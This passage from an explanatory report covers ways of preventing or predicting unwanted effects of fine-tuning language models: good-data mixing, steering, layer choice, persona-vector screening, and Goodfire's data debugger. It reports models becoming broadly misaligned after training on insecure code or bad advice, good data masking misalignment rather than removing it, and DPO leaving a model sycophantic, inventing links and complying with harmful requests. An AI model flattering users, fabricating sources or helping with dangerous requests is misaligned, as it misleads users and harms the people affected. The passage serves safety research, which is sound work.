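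### Mixing in good data

In the broadest comparison so far, Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. Besides the KL penalty, they tested preventative steering, inoculation prompting and mixing in good examples equal to 5% of the original data.

They chose the good examples either at random or by comparing how well aligned and misaligned models predict them:

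score = (misaligned models' loss − aligned model's loss) / aligned model's loss

If the misaligned models' average loss on an answer is 3 and the aligned model's is 1.5, the score is 1, ignoring a small constant that the formula adds to the denominator. A misaligned model is unlikely to write the high-scoring examples, so they should counteract misalignment most strongly. The researchers excluded refusals, which had made the trained models less coherent. This method needs some deliberately misaligned models, but not their activations.

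These are averages over the four datasets. "Narrow behaviour" is the share of bad answers on the subject used in training:

| Method | Misaligned answers elsewhere | Incoherent answers elsewhere | Narrow behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
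| Random good data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected good data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Selected good data and preventative steering prevented nearly all the misalignment. Steering kept the model more coherent, but on the advice datasets it also reduced how much the model learned of the narrow behaviour. On insecure code, the steered model learned the narrow behaviour almost as well as the unsteered one (51.3% against 51.6%), while misalignment elsewhere fell from 4.0% to 0.1%. Bad advice may be closer than insecure code to what the evil vector represents, in which case the same steering would block both the bad advice and the wider misalignment.

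A repair may not have that drawback, because it teaches good behaviour. On harmless supervised tasks, steering did no clear damage, and it raised the score on questions in Faroese from 41.6% to 48.8%.

Reinforcement learning was a serious exception. Training on mathematics normally raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the evil vector added during training, accuracy was only 66.0% at strength 1 and 38.3% at strength 5. Good data and inoculation prompting did not interfere with this learning. The vector probably also worsened the answers the model wrote for its own training.

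Selected good data gave the best overall results, but these tests mostly used ordinary questions. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, mixing in good data sometimes hid misalignment instead of preventing it, so a developer would still need to test prompts that resemble the bad training data.

### Choosing which layers to train

A developer can also use cruder knowledge of a model's internals. Mukherjee and colleagues found that training only the last three layers reduced the spread of unsafe behaviour, though not of sycophancy. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this lowered their measure of spread, the slope, for all ten pairs of subjects, with a median drop of 0.28 compared with training every layer. Changing LoRA's rank or the strength of a common penalty on large weights changed the slope by at most 0.13.

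Training only early layers could make the spread worse. In one test on OLMo 3 7B, training only the first three layers gave a slope of 1.15, compared with 0.82 for the whole model and 0.69 for the last three layers.

### Predicting what a dataset will teach

All these methods work better if the developer knows which side effect to prevent. Persona vectors can help identify it before training. For each prompt in a dataset, Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations for the training answer with those for the model's own answer. They then measured the average difference along a persona vector. A large positive value suggests that training will strengthen the vector's trait.

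They tested this on a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Training on the examples that scored highest for a trait produced more of that trait than training on random examples, and training on the lowest-scoring examples usually produced less. The pattern held after another model had removed examples that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining examples were hard to spot by reading. For instance, romantic role-play scored highly for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions encouraged hallucination.

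Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict preferences that training on apparently unrelated text can produce. They averaged the model's activations over the dataset, added the result to the untrained model's activations, and asked questions such as what its favourite animal was. This took about a fifth as much computing as training. These are the results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

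| Preference for | Before training | Predicted | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are good. The third has the right direction but greatly underestimates the change, and the fourth has the wrong direction. The researchers also tried a range of steering strengths and reported the best result. A developer could not pick the best strength without already knowing the answer.

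### Goodfire's data debugger

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has tried a more general approach and is building it into its Silico platform. Bhalla and colleagues, who developed it there, start with a preference dataset. They use a sparse autoencoder to find features in the preferred and rejected answers, then group features that tend to occur together. They predict that training will strengthen the features in groups that are more common in the preferred answers.

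The test of the method used Llama 3.1 8B and Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. Across groups of features, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much each group changed after DPO. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. The same autoencoder produced the predictions and measured the changes, on prompts from the same dataset, so these figures don't show how well the method would predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

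In a separate safety test, the model refused fewer harmful requests after training, which confirmed one important prediction. Some preferred answers in Dolci had complied with dangerous requests presented as fiction. The method also found problems that few people would think to test for. Training made the model flatter users who proposed nonsensical physics theories, invent links to resources on sensitive topics, and write fan fiction in which characters' flatulence kills fish.

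Preventing these changes was harder than predicting them. One of the better methods was reward shaping, which subtracts a penalty for the unwanted concept:

r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, s is how strongly the concept appears in an answer, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If two answers have rewards of 5 and 4 and concept strengths of 2 and 0, setting λ to 1 changes the rewards to 3 and 4, so training now favours the second answer.

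In models with up to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the most consistent way to increase refusals of harmful requests while keeping most of the improvement in general ability. It was less precise for formatting, where trying to reduce one habit, such as bold text, often reduced others, such as emoji and tables. Using sparse-autoencoder features limited these side effects but also removed less of the target habit.

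Of four faults tied to particular kinds of prompt, the best method significantly reduced only the invented links, and it did not return them to their original level. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* acknowledges that the company could not completely fix the links or the physics flattery. The attempt to reduce sycophancy in general also failed. A stronger penalty lowered it only to about its level before DPO, which was already high, and then began to damage general ability. Bhalla and colleagues think Dolci contains too few examples of general sycophancy for reward shaping to work on.

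Ai2, which publishes Dolci, described the work favourably in September 2026. But its article reports Goodfire's own experiments, not a separate test, so the main evidence for the tool still comes from the company offering it.
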